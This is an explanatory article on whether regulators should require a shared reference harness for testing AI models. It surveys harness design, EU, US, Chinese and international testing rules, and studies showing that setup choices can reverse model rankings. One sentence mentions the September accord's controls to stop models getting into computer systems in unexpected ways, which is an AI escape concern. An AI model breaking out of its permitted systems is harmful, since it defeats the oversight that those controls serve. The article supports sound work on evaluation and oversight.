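# Should regulators require a shared reference harness for testing AI models?

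## What an evaluation harness is and what a rule could fix

In an AI evaluation, someone gives a model a set of tasks and grades the results. Testers asked early chatbots a question, and a person or a program marked the answer. Developers now sell models that work through a job in many steps, reading files, running programs and correcting their own mistakes. A language model only produces text, so other software has to turn that text into actions and return the results. That software is the harness, and it covers everything around the model during a test: the prompts, the tools, the control loop, the memory, the retry rules and the limits. The US standards agency NIST (2026) describes an AI agent as at least one model plus "scaffolding software" that gives it tools. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines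 the harness as everything except the model.

Regulators have reason to care about the harness because it affects a model's score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests of AI models, reports that switching the harness moved one model's result on a coding test by up to 11 percentage points and another's by up to 15. Developers usually choose the harness behind the scores they publish, so two published numbers may not measure the same thing. One remedy is a reference harness, which a regulator names as the official harness for a given test. Supporters want to require every developer to test with it, so that differences in score reflect differences between models. Opponents want testers to pick the harness that suits the model and disclose their choice, because a single fixed setup can hide what some models can do. Others would require one run in the reference harness as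 a baseline and add tests in other harnesses.

Engineers use "harness" to mean two different things. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines an "evaluation harness" as the infrastructure that assigns tasks, records the steps, grades the results and adds them up, and an "agent harness" as the system that lets a model act. The dispute over a required harness is mostly about the agent harness. General software for running tests and logging results is called an evaluation framework, and testers can build many different harnesses inside one framework.

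### One coding task from start to finish

Anthropic gives an example task in which a program lets people log in with an empty password, and the model has to fix the flaw. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how OpenAI's coding harness, Codex CLI, takes a model through such tasks. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, describe in unusual detail the settings a tester could choose instead. They built a minimal, an improved and a full harness, ran three models in each on 100 coding problems, and published the specifications.

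At the start of the run, the tester puts a copy of the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do no damage, and Codex assembles the prompt, the text that the model will read. The prompt combines general instructions (some of which OpenAI writes for a specific model), descriptions of the available tools, rules about which folders the model may change, the name of the current folder and the task itself. The harness's author must choose the wording and the tools. Barbaste and colleagues found that the harness mini-SWE-agent has one tool, the command line, while Claude Code has 43. Zhang and colleagues' minimal harness gives the model a long description of every available tool, while their improved harness gives it short descriptions of only the tools relevant to the task.

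The model reads the prompt and replies with a request to run a command that prints the login file. The reply is only text, so the harness has to recognise it as a request before the command can run. Models sometimes get the format wrong. The minimal harness in the experiment allows one malformed reply, whereas the other two first try to fix the reply. A model that has found the bug can therefore still fail because of a misplaced bracket.

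Codex then runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The model keeps no memory between calls beyond what the harness includes. The model reads the login file, requests an edit, requests a run of the program's tests, reads the failures and tries again. The harness's author chooses what the model may do without permission and how the harness reports a failure, for instance as raw error text or a short structured message. Internet access is another choice, and it is important in a test because a model with a search tool may find the answer online. NIST suggests that testers standardise, for each benchmark, what agents may and may not do.

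After enough of these rounds, the prompt approaches the context window, the most text a model can handle in one call. Codex handles this by compaction, which replaces the prompt with a shorter substitute once it passes a set length, so the run can continue. The minimal harness of Zhang and colleagues keeps the full history, up to roughly 200,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). The other two harnesses stop at 32,000, summarise older steps and use a keyword search to bring back the five most relevant ones. Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK government's AI Security Institute, supports both compaction and trimming messages. The right choice can depend on the model. Anthropic found that compaction alone was not enough for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on long tasks, and its engineers had to clear the context completely and restart the model with a written summary of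 the work.

Tests can also go wrong for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a command that hangs or a dropped network connection. The minimal harness never retries a failed tool. The improved one tries up to three times, waiting longer each time. The full one also saves checkpoints and can return to an earlier state if the model starts repeating itself. Testers also need a policy for failures outside the harness. In an experiment on companies that host models, Epoch AI retried each failed call up to three times and counted it as a wrong answer if it still failed. For its regular published results, it normally resolves such errors before reporting a score.

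Codex ends the run when the model sends a closing message instead of another tool request. That message may wrongly state that the login is now secure, and harnesses differ in how much they check before accepting it. The improved and full harnesses reject a submission that changes nothing, while the minimal one accepts it. Hard limits also end a run. Zhang and colleagues allowed 50 steps and 120 seconds per step. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a hacking test with unlimited guesses, in which the run ended when the model submitted the correct answer, overflowed its context window or used 2.5 million tokens. A sample hacking task in the documentation of the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* allows three guesses and 30 messages, which makes the test much harder.

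The last step is scoring. In Anthropic's example, tests check that the repaired program refuses an empty password, whatever the model said in its closing message. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 real software problems, counts a repair only if it makes the failing tests pass and breaks none of the tests that passed before. The tester then has to combine several attempts into one number. Anthropic contrasts pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, with pass^k, the chance that all of them do. If a model succeeds on 75 percent of attempts in a given harness, its pass@3 is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98 percent, and its pass^3 is 0.75³, or about 42 percent.

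Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, a study of AI agents on medical tasks, reduce the whole loop to three procedures, *h* = (*C*, *U*, *T*). Let *s*ₜ stand for the state of the run at step *t*: the history, the files, the plan and the remaining budget. Until *T*(*s*ₜ) signals a stop, the harness repeats:

*c*ₜ = *C*(*s*ₜ)
*a*ₜ ~ π(· | *c*ₜ)
(*o*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁) ~ *U*(· | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

*C* builds the context *c*ₜ that the model sees. The model, π, responds with an action *a*ₜ. *U* carries out the action, collects the result *o*ₜ and updates the state. Only the action comes from the model. A separate function scores the record of the finished run between 0 and 1, so a regulator could fix either the scoring or the harness without fixing the other.

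### Five things a rule could fix

A law that called for "standardised testing" could mean at least five different things.

| A rule that fixes only the… | settles… | and leaves open… |
|---|---|---|
| Task set | the questions or jobs the model receives | the prompts and tools, the number of attempts, the grading |
| Harness | the prompts, tools, control loop, memory and retry rules | which tasks to use, how much to spend, what counts as success |
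| Budget | the tokens, time, attempts and money a model may spend on a task | how the harness spends them |
| Scoring | how finished work becomes a number | how the model produced the work |
| Evaluation framework | the software that runs tests and logs results | almost everything else, including the harness |

Fixing the tasks is the most familiar form of standardisation, but it may achieve less than people assume, because the same tasks can be run in different harnesses. SWE-bench has two kinds of leaderboard. The original accepts any system, including elaborate ones that make several attempts and review their own work. The other, Bash Only, runs every model in mini-SWE-agent, with only a command line, on the same 500 problems as SWE-bench Verified. A score of 70 percent on SWE-bench Verified could come from either arrangement. Researchers sometimes leave the harness open on purpose. *InfoOrgBench*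 (2026), which has models sort scattered records into folders, tested nine models in five harnesses each. It captured the final files from outside the agent and graded all 45 combinations in the same way.

The harness enforces the budget, but a rule could specify the harness without setting the budget's limits. The UK AI Security Institute's Inspect software has separate settings for messages, tokens, turns, time and cost, and each needs a value. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a British cyber test in which raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59 percent. If a rule fixed the harness but let developers choose the budget, the richest developer could get a better score by spending more on the test.

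Scoring is the least controversial of the five. NAAIMES is a network of ten members, including the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. Its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), advises testers always to use the same criteria and graders for every model. The network is more cautious about prompts and settings, and says the right degree of standardisation depends on what the tester wants to learn.

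The evaluation framework is the easiest part for a regulator to get wrong. An Inspect test has three parts: a dataset, a "solver" that produces the answers and a scorer. The solver can be a single call to the model, the tester's own agent, or a commercial product such as Claude Code or Codex CLI. A law requiring Inspect would make logs easier to compare and reduce programming errors, but two developers who complied could still test in completely different harnesses. The European Union's AI Act asks providers of the most capable general-purpose models to follow "standardised protocols and tools", a phrase that could cover any row of the table. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that the Act offers little guidance on what this involves.

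Even a rule that fixed all five would leave the model's own settings open. NAAIMES asks testers to record how much reasoning effort they requested, whether the model's safeguards were on, and which company hosted it, because different hosts can serve the same model with materially different capabilities. To change only the harness, Wang and colleagues had to hold constant the model version, hosting software, context window, one-hour deadline and random seeds. To compare models fairly, a regulator would need a similar list.

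### Three uses of a test result

How much of this a rule should fix depends on what the score is for. A government or a customer may want to rank models, to estimate the most a model can do, or to check whether its safeguards hold. OpenAI distinguishes the same three purposes and recommends a different choice of harness for each.

Ranking models requires testing them under the same conditions and comparing their scores. A ministry choosing between two models for its staff needs to know that the gap between them is real. It matters less whether both would have scored ten points higher in a better harness, provided that harness would have helped them equally.

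A regulator who wants to know whether a model could carry out a serious cyberattack needs to know the most the model can do, rather than how it ranks. Finding this out requires elicitation, which means adjusting the prompts, tools, harness and budget to draw out what the model can do. A success shows that the model has the ability, but a failure may only show that the tester's setup held the model back, which is called under-elicitation. Elicitation can also go too far and fit the setup to the test questions. NAAIMES therefore suggests that testers split the tasks into separate groups: two to five tasks for first experiments, about 70 to 80 percent for tuning, and the remaining 20 to 30 percent for the final score, which testers should not look at while they tune.

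Safeguard tests measure the protections around a model, such as filters, monitors and its training to refuse dangerous requests. The tester plays the attacker and may build any harness an attacker would build. The safeguards must be on for these tests, but they can spoil a test of ability, because a model that refuses a task scores the same as one that cannot do it. The same hacking exercise can therefore require safeguards to be on or off, depending on whether the regulator wants to measure the safeguards or the model's ability.

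### Decisions any rule must take

Somebody has to write the reference harness. A state body could do it, as the UK AI Security Institute did when it wrote Inspect with the company Meridian Labs, or a regulator could adopt a benchmark team's harness, such as mini-SWE-agent. OpenAI mentions its own open-source Codex CLI as a possible fixed harness for comparing coding agents. Rival companies would have grounds to object, because Codex contains instructions that OpenAI wrote for specific OpenAI models, according to Bolin. Whoever writes the harness also has to maintain it. The SWE-bench team gives each change to its fixed setup a version number and makes only general repairs and clearer prompts, without tuning the setup for higher scores.

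Somebody also has to run the tests, and it need not be whoever wrote them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) sorts legal provisions by who performs the evaluation. Its categories include the model's developer, the company that deploys it, an independent third party, a national authority, a sectoral regulator and a standards body. Developers know their models best and can test early, but they have an interest in the result. Outsiders don't have that interest, but they need money, staff and access to the model.

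A regulator can decide separately whether to publish the harness and whether to publish the tasks. If the harness is public, anyone can inspect it for faults and repeat the test, but developers can also practise on it. Keeping the tasks secret limits the benefit of practice. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, NIST has begun to test models on data they have not seen before. A regulator could combine a public harness with secret tasks of this sort.

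A rule must also define what it covers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, notes that regulators tend to set thresholds by computing power, revenue or spending, because these are easy to administer and companies can predict which side they will fall on. The proposal uses a twelve-month threshold but acknowledges that any single threshold has problems, and it recommends thresholds that officials can adjust as the technology changes. It cites the computing power used in a model's initial training as an early measure that went wrong. A harness rule would also have to state whether an old model in a new harness requires a new test, since a company can improve its product by changing only the harness.

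Finally, a score can simply be published, or it can have legal consequences. The draft guidance in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* is voluntary and carries no penalty for a poor result. A stricter law could delay the release of any model that scores above a certain level, or impose extra duties on its developer. Developers have a reason to seek high scores in a public ranking but low scores on a test with a danger threshold, and a developer that runs its own test can get a low score simply by putting little effort into elicitation. Legal consequences also make a poor choice of harness more serious. If a law applied to every model that solved at least half of a task set, a model that solved 45 percent in one harness and 56 percent in another would be covered only if the regulator had picked the second.

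## What laws and official testers ask for now

No law in the European Union, the United States or China currently requires developers to test in one named harness. The EU's AI Act comes closest in its wording, because it requires "standardised protocols and tools", but it does not define the phrase. China sets the size of the test and the pass mark but lets each company write the questions. The US government has its own voluntary testing framework for the most advanced models, which is secret and so may include an official harness. The testing details that officials have set publicly are mostly tasks and scoring.

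### The European Union

The AI Act puts extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable models. *Article 55*, in activemind.legal's copy of the Act, requires them to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The evaluation must follow "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" and include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The provider must document that testing.

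That phrase could mean anything from a task set to a complete harness, and the article doesn't name anyone to set the standard. The phrase's two requirements are also in tension, because developers keep improving their harnesses while committees work to agree on a standard. A harness agreed two years ago would be standardised but no longer reflect the state of the art, while a provider's excellent private harness would not be standardised.

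Until a harmonised standard exists, providers may rely on the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply. NAAIMES notes in its guidance that Appendix 3 of the code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A test has internal validity if the result comes from the model and not from a fault in the test, such as a broken tool. It has external validity if the result holds under real conditions, and it is reproducible if someone else can repeat it and get a similar answer. A provider can meet all three requirements in its own harness. Reproducibility, for instance, only requires the provider to record the harness well enough for others to run it again.

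Appendix 3 also calls for state-of-the-art elicitation. Companies that sign the code commit to techniques that reduce the risk of under-elicitation, including changes to the harness, the tools and the computing power. Their elicitation has to match both what realistic attackers could manage and how customers will use the model. A provider that expects customers to run its model inside a coding agent should therefore test it in something equivalent. This weighs against a single harness, because models with different users may need different ones.

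A harmonised standard, which the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, could change the position. Under Article 55, a provider that follows one gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning the Commission presumes that it has met the duties the standard covers. A standard could name a reference harness, but the harness would still not be strictly compulsory, because a provider that follows neither the code nor the standard can show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. Most companies would probably prefer the presumption to arguing their case individually, so the harness would become the default.

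The Commission can also test models itself. *Article 92* of the EU AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model when the provider's documents are not enough to establish compliance. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Before either type of evaluation, it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission may appoint independent experts to run the evaluation and demand access to the model, including its source code. It can fine a provider that refuses access.

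The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, requires each decision requesting access to a model to specify the "technical means, tools, components, and conditions" by which the provider grants it. These tools are for reaching the model. The regulation doesn't prescribe any software for the test itself, so the Commission's testers can use a different harness for each evaluation.

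Their access may cover the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change the system while the model is running. It can include everything the provider's own employees have. The Commission may also set minimum speeds for the connection. Speed matters because an agent may need hundreds of replies to finish a job, so on a slow connection it can run out of time, which makes a capable model look weak.

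The Commission may also order the provider to switch off any logging that could record the testers' access, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. Otherwise, the provider could read the tasks and the harness's prompts in its logs and prepare its next model for them.

The rules for outside experts concern independence and security more than method. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares ownership or staff with any provider, and any contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months. Providers can object to an expert they think is not independent. The regulation does not specify how experts should set up a test, so two experts examining rival models could use quite different harnesses.

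The choice of harness could still have legal consequences. Before fining a provider, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply, in which the provider could argue that the harness misrepresented its model. In urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage, the Commission can keep a model off the market based on a preliminary finding that the provider broke the rules. A provider facing that risk would have good reason to want to know the harness in advance.

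### Secret tests in the United States

The American framework began with the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026. The order gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes that designation. Under the framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement.

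*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that officials finished the framework by the August deadline. People familiar with the framework described some of its contents to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the ones they would release, which should make the results more relevant to the final product.

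None of the reported details describes the harness. The White House decided to share the framework only with companies in the process, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) and Forlini (2026) in Fortune. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, had sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. But the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

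Keeping the tasks secret at least stops companies from preparing their models for the test. Keeping the harness secret is harder to defend when a test has a threshold, because outsiders cannot check whether the agencies tested two companies' models in the same way or tried seriously to elicit the models' capabilities.

These problems are more serious if the results affect companies. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only". If this advocacy group is right, a classified test may already influence which models reach the public, and companies have no published rule to check it against.

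### NIST's public guidance and tests

NIST has worked more openly, and its guidance mostly leaves the choice of harness to the tester. NAAIMES drew on NIST's draft on benchmark testing, AI 800-2, for three principles of test design: comparability, external validity and cost control. These principles often conflict. Using one harness for every model makes scores easier to compare, but a customer may use the model in a very different one. Testing in both would give a fuller picture but cost more. The guidance lets testers balance the three principles according to their purpose.

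A second NIST draft, AI 200-2, released in August 2026, goes further towards custom testing. It describes a four-stage method called the TEVV-Athlon (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation), which an organisation uses to assemble events and tools around its own objectives. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as an alternative to "one-size-fits-all tests". The draft is meant to help each organisation answer its own question rather than to rank every model on the market.

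NIST's new AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) is much closer to a common official test. In the programme's road map, NIST (2026) invites data providers to submit an original dataset that others cannot access and a meaningful task to perform on it. It also invites model providers to submit models, which NIST tests in a closed environment so that developers cannot train on the test data. NIST uses the same data, metrics and scoring for everyone, much as it has long done for face recognition software, and publishes each model's name and scores with a measure of uncertainty. Participation is voluntary.

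NIST's *AITE Overview* describes the three tests the programme started with, and NIST's *AITE Test Results* reports the initial results, which come from one example model. Lower scores are better in all three tests.

| Test | What the model receives | What it must answer | Trials | Measure | Example model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dot control | Text and an image of electrical measurements from a tiny semiconductor device | The probability that the image shows two dots, one dot or none | 641 | Mean squared error | 0.27 |
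| Genome variant curation | An image of a small region of the genome and a description of genetic variants | Whether all the variants were correctly identified | 10,000 | Average error rate | 0.56 |
| Public safety events | Three frames from a video and a fixed prompt | Whether the frames show a public safety event | 3,000 | Detection cost | 0.07 |

The genome result shows how hard it can be to interpret a score from a single setup. The measure gives equal weight to wrongly accepting variants and wrongly rejecting them, so a coin toss would average 0.5. The example model scored slightly below that, by more than the margin of error. The model may be unable to read this kind of image, or the way the test presents the question may have lowered its score. Testers would have to try other prompts to find out.

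The public safety test shows how much a fixed scoring rule can decide. In the test's specification, NIST treats a false alarm as 20 times as costly as a missed event, and assumes that an event is happening in 1 percent of cases. The final measure is

cost = *P*(miss) + β × *P*(false alarm)

where *P*(miss) is the share of real events that the model misses, and *P*(false alarm) is the share of uneventful scenes that it flags. The weight β is 20 × 0.99 / 0.01, or 1,980. One false alarm in every 1,980 uneventful scenes therefore costs as much as missing every real event. A developer who could write the prompt would tell the model to answer yes only when it was almost certain. NIST fixes the prompt, so all models face the same wording, whether or not it suits them.

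AITE therefore standardises much, but its first tests barely involve a harness. The model receives text and images and returns an answer. It does not search files, run programs or recover from its own mistakes, so NIST does not yet have to decide which tools to give an agent or how to shorten its history when the prompt grows too long. According to NIST's *FAQs*, developers can submit any model that works with the programme's interface and meets its evaluation criteria. Under the road map, the programme would grow to hundreds of tests, and NIST would need more detailed rules if some of them involved agents.

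The programme is also too new to show whether leading developers will volunteer. NIST planned to accept very few additional models and tests in the first phase. It also warns that results on the current tasks may not carry over to new data. A ministry choosing a general office assistant would learn little from even a carefully measured score on quantum dots.

### The September accord and proposed US laws

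The most recent American commitments concern audits and internal controls. President Trump and leading AI companies agreed to an accord in September 2026. *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) reported that the accord raised questions about enforcement. In December, officials and companies set deadlines for four of its central goals. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) notes that the accord is nonbinding.

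The White House met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree deadlines for audits and internal controls. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies promised to have in-house safety teams and outside auditors in place by 31 December 2026. By then they are also to announce a process for internal controls, partly to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent board committee meet by that date to review its compliance.

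These commitments specify who will check the companies and by when. The announced terms do not give the auditors a common harness or task set, so six companies could hire six auditors who each test differently. Their reports might be useful to the boards that receive them, but comparing safety results across companies would be risky. The minimum standards could address this, although their published description covers controls and does not mention test methods.

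US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create a programme in the Department of Energy to offer "standardized and classified testing" of advanced AI systems, and would require developers to take part before deploying one. This is the clearest American proposal for standard federal tests, but it leaves their design to the department, which could standardise the tasks and still adapt the harness to each model.

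The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, has a section on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of NIST that tests advanced models. It also has a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection. Independent verification would put someone other than the developer in charge of checking, but the verifiers would also need common rules about harnesses and budgets to produce comparable scores.

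California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large developers to publish their own frameworks for assessing catastrophic risks and explain how they take national and international standards into account. A developer can meet these requirements with its own harness. If a standards body adopted an official harness, the law could give it some influence, because developers would have to explain how they had taken it into account.

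### China's question banks

China specifies its test in more numerical detail than the EU or the United States. Companies that offer generative AI services to the public must carry out a security assessment, described in a 2024 technical document, TC260-003. The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks, such as illegal content, discrimination and privacy violations. It then draws at least 1,000 questions at random, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable.

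Separate question banks test refusals. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5 percent of a sample that it should answer. The second limit keeps a company from passing by making the model refuse almost everything. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025 and continues this approach.

These requirements set the size of the test, the subjects and the pass marks. They do not give companies a shared set of questions, so two services can both score 90 percent on different tests. They also do not specify a harness. This matters less than it would in a hacking test, because the assessment mainly covers a model's written answers. The gap becomes more serious when a service can use tools, since a model that writes acceptable answers may still take harmful actions.

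### International guidance and joint tests

The NAAIMES guidance of July 2026 is the closest thing to an international position on harnesses. It fixes the scoring, but how far it fixes prompts and settings depends on the purpose of the test. The network reasons that a prompt that works badly for a particular model reveals little about what the model could do with a suitable one. A tester who wants to know how a product will behave for customers should instead imitate how those customers will use it.

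Testers who use this freedom should record every change they make to the setup during elicitation, why they made it and how it affected the results. They should also record the settings they rejected, so that readers can tell whether one model received a day of adjustment and another only an hour. The network also recommends keeping complete logs, including the model's inputs and outputs, and recording the exact version of the test code. With those records, another tester could rerun the evaluation or change one setting to see whether the result holds.

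The guidance does not cover tests of agents, and cites the design of the harness as one reason. It refers readers to other documents for these tests, including NIST's AI 800-2 and a protocol from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The ten members have agreed on general principles for automated tests, but not on a common way to test agents, the systems for which the harness matters most.

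In the network's first joint exercise, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, multilingual ability and whether it invented facts not in a supplied text. They reported that small differences in method, and in how testers optimised the model, could affect the results. The exercise used one model and fairly simple tasks, so it cannot show how large the effect would be for an agent. A third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, but the network's guidance a year later still left agent tests to other documents.

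## The case for one required harness

Current rules mostly let developers choose how to test their own models. Supporters of a required harness want to remove that choice because developers have a conflict of interest and can pick the setup that produces the score they want. When developers use different setups, a regulator comparing their scores cannot tell how much of each gap comes from the models. Legal thresholds also become unfair, because two equally capable models can score on opposite sides of a threshold.

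Developers' methods differ, often for innocent reasons. The blog post *toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, by the person who wrote OpenAI's critique of SWE-bench Verified, describes how three companies ran that coding test. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 problems and gave it a planning tool. For Claude 4 it used all 500, dropped the planning tool and turned reasoning off. It averaged five runs for Opus 4.5, then 25 runs with reasoning on for Opus 4.6, then five again for Opus 4.7. OpenAI has used only 477 problems since its o3-mini model. Google averaged ten runs for Gemini 3, apparently on the full set. The blogger partly blames the rush before a launch, when technical faults can spoil a few runs and nobody wants to delay the release to repeat them.

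Some of these changes are harmless. Averaging 25 runs instead of five makes a score steadier but does not raise it on average. Leaving out problems, however, can raise the score. A model that solves 350 of 500 problems scores 70 percent, but it scores 73.4 percent if its developer leaves out 23 problems that it fails.

### What it is worth to pick the best of ten

Suppose a developer can choose among many setups that experts would find equally defensible, and the model's scores across them follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If the developer tries *n* of them and reports the best, the expected score is

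μ + σ*d*ₙ, where *d*ₙ = *n* ∫ *x* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)ⁿ⁻¹ d*x*

Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution. For ten setups, *d*ₙ is 1.54. With a standard deviation of 3 points, reporting the best of ten adds about 4.6 points on average, although the model has not changed.

| Setups tried | *d*ₙ | Points added if σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.5 |
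| 10 | 1.54 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 7.5 |

A rival with an equally good model that tries only one setup will usually lose. Each of the eleven scores is equally likely to be the highest, and ten of them belong to the developer that searched, so that developer wins ten times in eleven. Even if the rival's model is really 3 points better, the rival loses about two times in three.

If both companies try ten setups, their gains cancel out on average and the ranking is less distorted. When a score is compared with a fixed threshold, there is no rival's gain to offset the developer's choice of setup. Suppose a law imposes extra duties on any model that scores 50 or more on a test of dangerous abilities, and a model averages 52 across the ten setups. Its developer would prefer to report the lowest of the ten scores, which averages 47.4, below the threshold.

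The 3 points are an assumption, and the spread would be smaller if the setups closely resembled one another. But the effect can appear without cheating, because a team that keeps fixing its harness until the score looks right is also picking from several results.

### Reversed rankings in SafetyRepro

In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) measured how much ordinary setup choices can change a result. They tested three small open models (Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B), compressed to run on consumer hardware. The tests used about 295 questions from each of five benchmarks related to alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as people intend.

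They then varied four parts of the setup. They wrote four prompt templates, used three settings for how randomly the model picks its words, and put zero, three or five worked examples in the prompt. They also scored answers in two ways. In the first, software reads the answer from the model's text. In the second, it picks the listed answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. Some combinations do not work, which left 48 setups for each of four benchmarks and 12 for the fifth. Across three models, that makes 612 combinations, or cells.

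For any two models, Li and colleagues counted the setups in which each scored higher. They divided the smaller count by the total number of setups to get a flip rate, which is zero if one model never scores lower than the other and at most 0.5. The table shows the pair with the highest flip rate on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Setups won by the less frequent winner | Flip rate | Rankings of the three models that occurred, out of six |
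|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | 23 of 48 | 0.479 | 5 |
| BBQ | Social bias | 21 of 48 | 0.438 | 4 |
| ToxiGen | Recognising implicit hate | 17 of 48 | 0.354 | 5 |
| XSTest | Refusing harmless requests | 14 of 48 | 0.292 | 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Social bias | 3 of 12 | 0.250 | 3 |

On XSTest, a tester could therefore produce any ranking of the three models by choosing the setup. Unusual setups account for only some of the reversals. When the researchers removed the most random setting and the prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, five of the six rankings still occurred on XSTest, and the TruthfulQA flip rate fell only to 0.407, but the reversals on CrowS-Pairs disappeared.

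Standardizing the scoring alone would have solved only part of the problem. When the researchers scored TruthfulQA only by probabilities, all 12 setups ranked the models in the same order, but the flip rate was still 0.361 when they scored only written answers. A regulator would also need to standardize the prompts to be sure of a stable ranking.

### What this means for a pass mark

Li and colleagues also asked how often two setups would disagree about whether a model passes. Suppose a share *p* of *n* setups puts the model above the pass mark. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of setups, and *np* × *n*(1 − *p*) of those pairs contain one pass and one fail. Dividing the second number by the first gives the compliance flip rate:

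CFR = [2*n*/(*n* − 1)] × *p*(1 − *p*)

Mistral on TruthfulQA is the worst case at a pass mark of 50 percent. It passed in 24 of 48 setups, so two auditors who picked different setups at random would disagree about it 51 percent of the time, the highest rate possible with 48 setups. If it had passed in 42, they would have disagreed 22 percent of the time.

The rate of disagreement depends heavily on the pass mark. At 50 percent, all three models passed ToxiGen and XSTest in every setup, so auditors would never have disagreed. At 70 percent, they would sometimes have disagreed about each model on both benchmarks. A shared harness therefore matters most for models near the pass mark, where the legal consequences are also most likely to be disputed.

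### One test in three frameworks

In a separate experiment, the researchers ran an uncompressed Qwen model through three popular evaluation frameworks, using settings that were meant to be the same. On TruthfulQA, the model scored 46.0 percent in lm-evaluation-harness, 61.7 in HELM and 67.7 in Inspect, a spread of 21.7 points. On BBQ, which only two of the frameworks include, it scored 91.0 in HELM and 68.3 in Inspect, a gap of 22.7 points.

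These gaps reflect more than the software, because the frameworks scored different things. On TruthfulQA, lm-evaluation-harness compares the probabilities of complete answers, while Inspect compares the probabilities of the letters A to D. Each framework also drew its own sample of 300 questions, and the samples may not have matched. This is still a practical problem for regulators, because two companies could use the same benchmark, model and settings and report scores 22 points apart.

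The main experiment has limits too. The models are small and compressed, the researchers chose the setups by hand, and they used only one sample of questions per benchmark. Compression alone probably does not explain the reversals, because rerunning a few setups without it preserved the ranking in 17 of 18 cases. Model size matters more. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the gap between the best and worst of four setups shrank from 22 points to 4 on ToxiGen but grew from 49 to 63 on TruthfulQA. None of the tests involves a task with many steps, where the harness has a larger role.

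The study therefore shows that reasonable choices can reverse a ranking, but not how often published rankings of leading models are wrong. It also exposes a weakness in the case for a required harness, since two regulators who each adopted one of the 48 TruthfulQA setups could have obtained consistent but opposite rankings. The rule would move the choice of setup from developers to the regulator. Supporters can reply that a regulator has no product to sell and has to choose once for everybody. That is a good argument that the rule would be fair, but it doesn't show that the chosen setup would be accurate.

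### Who wants a common test, and why

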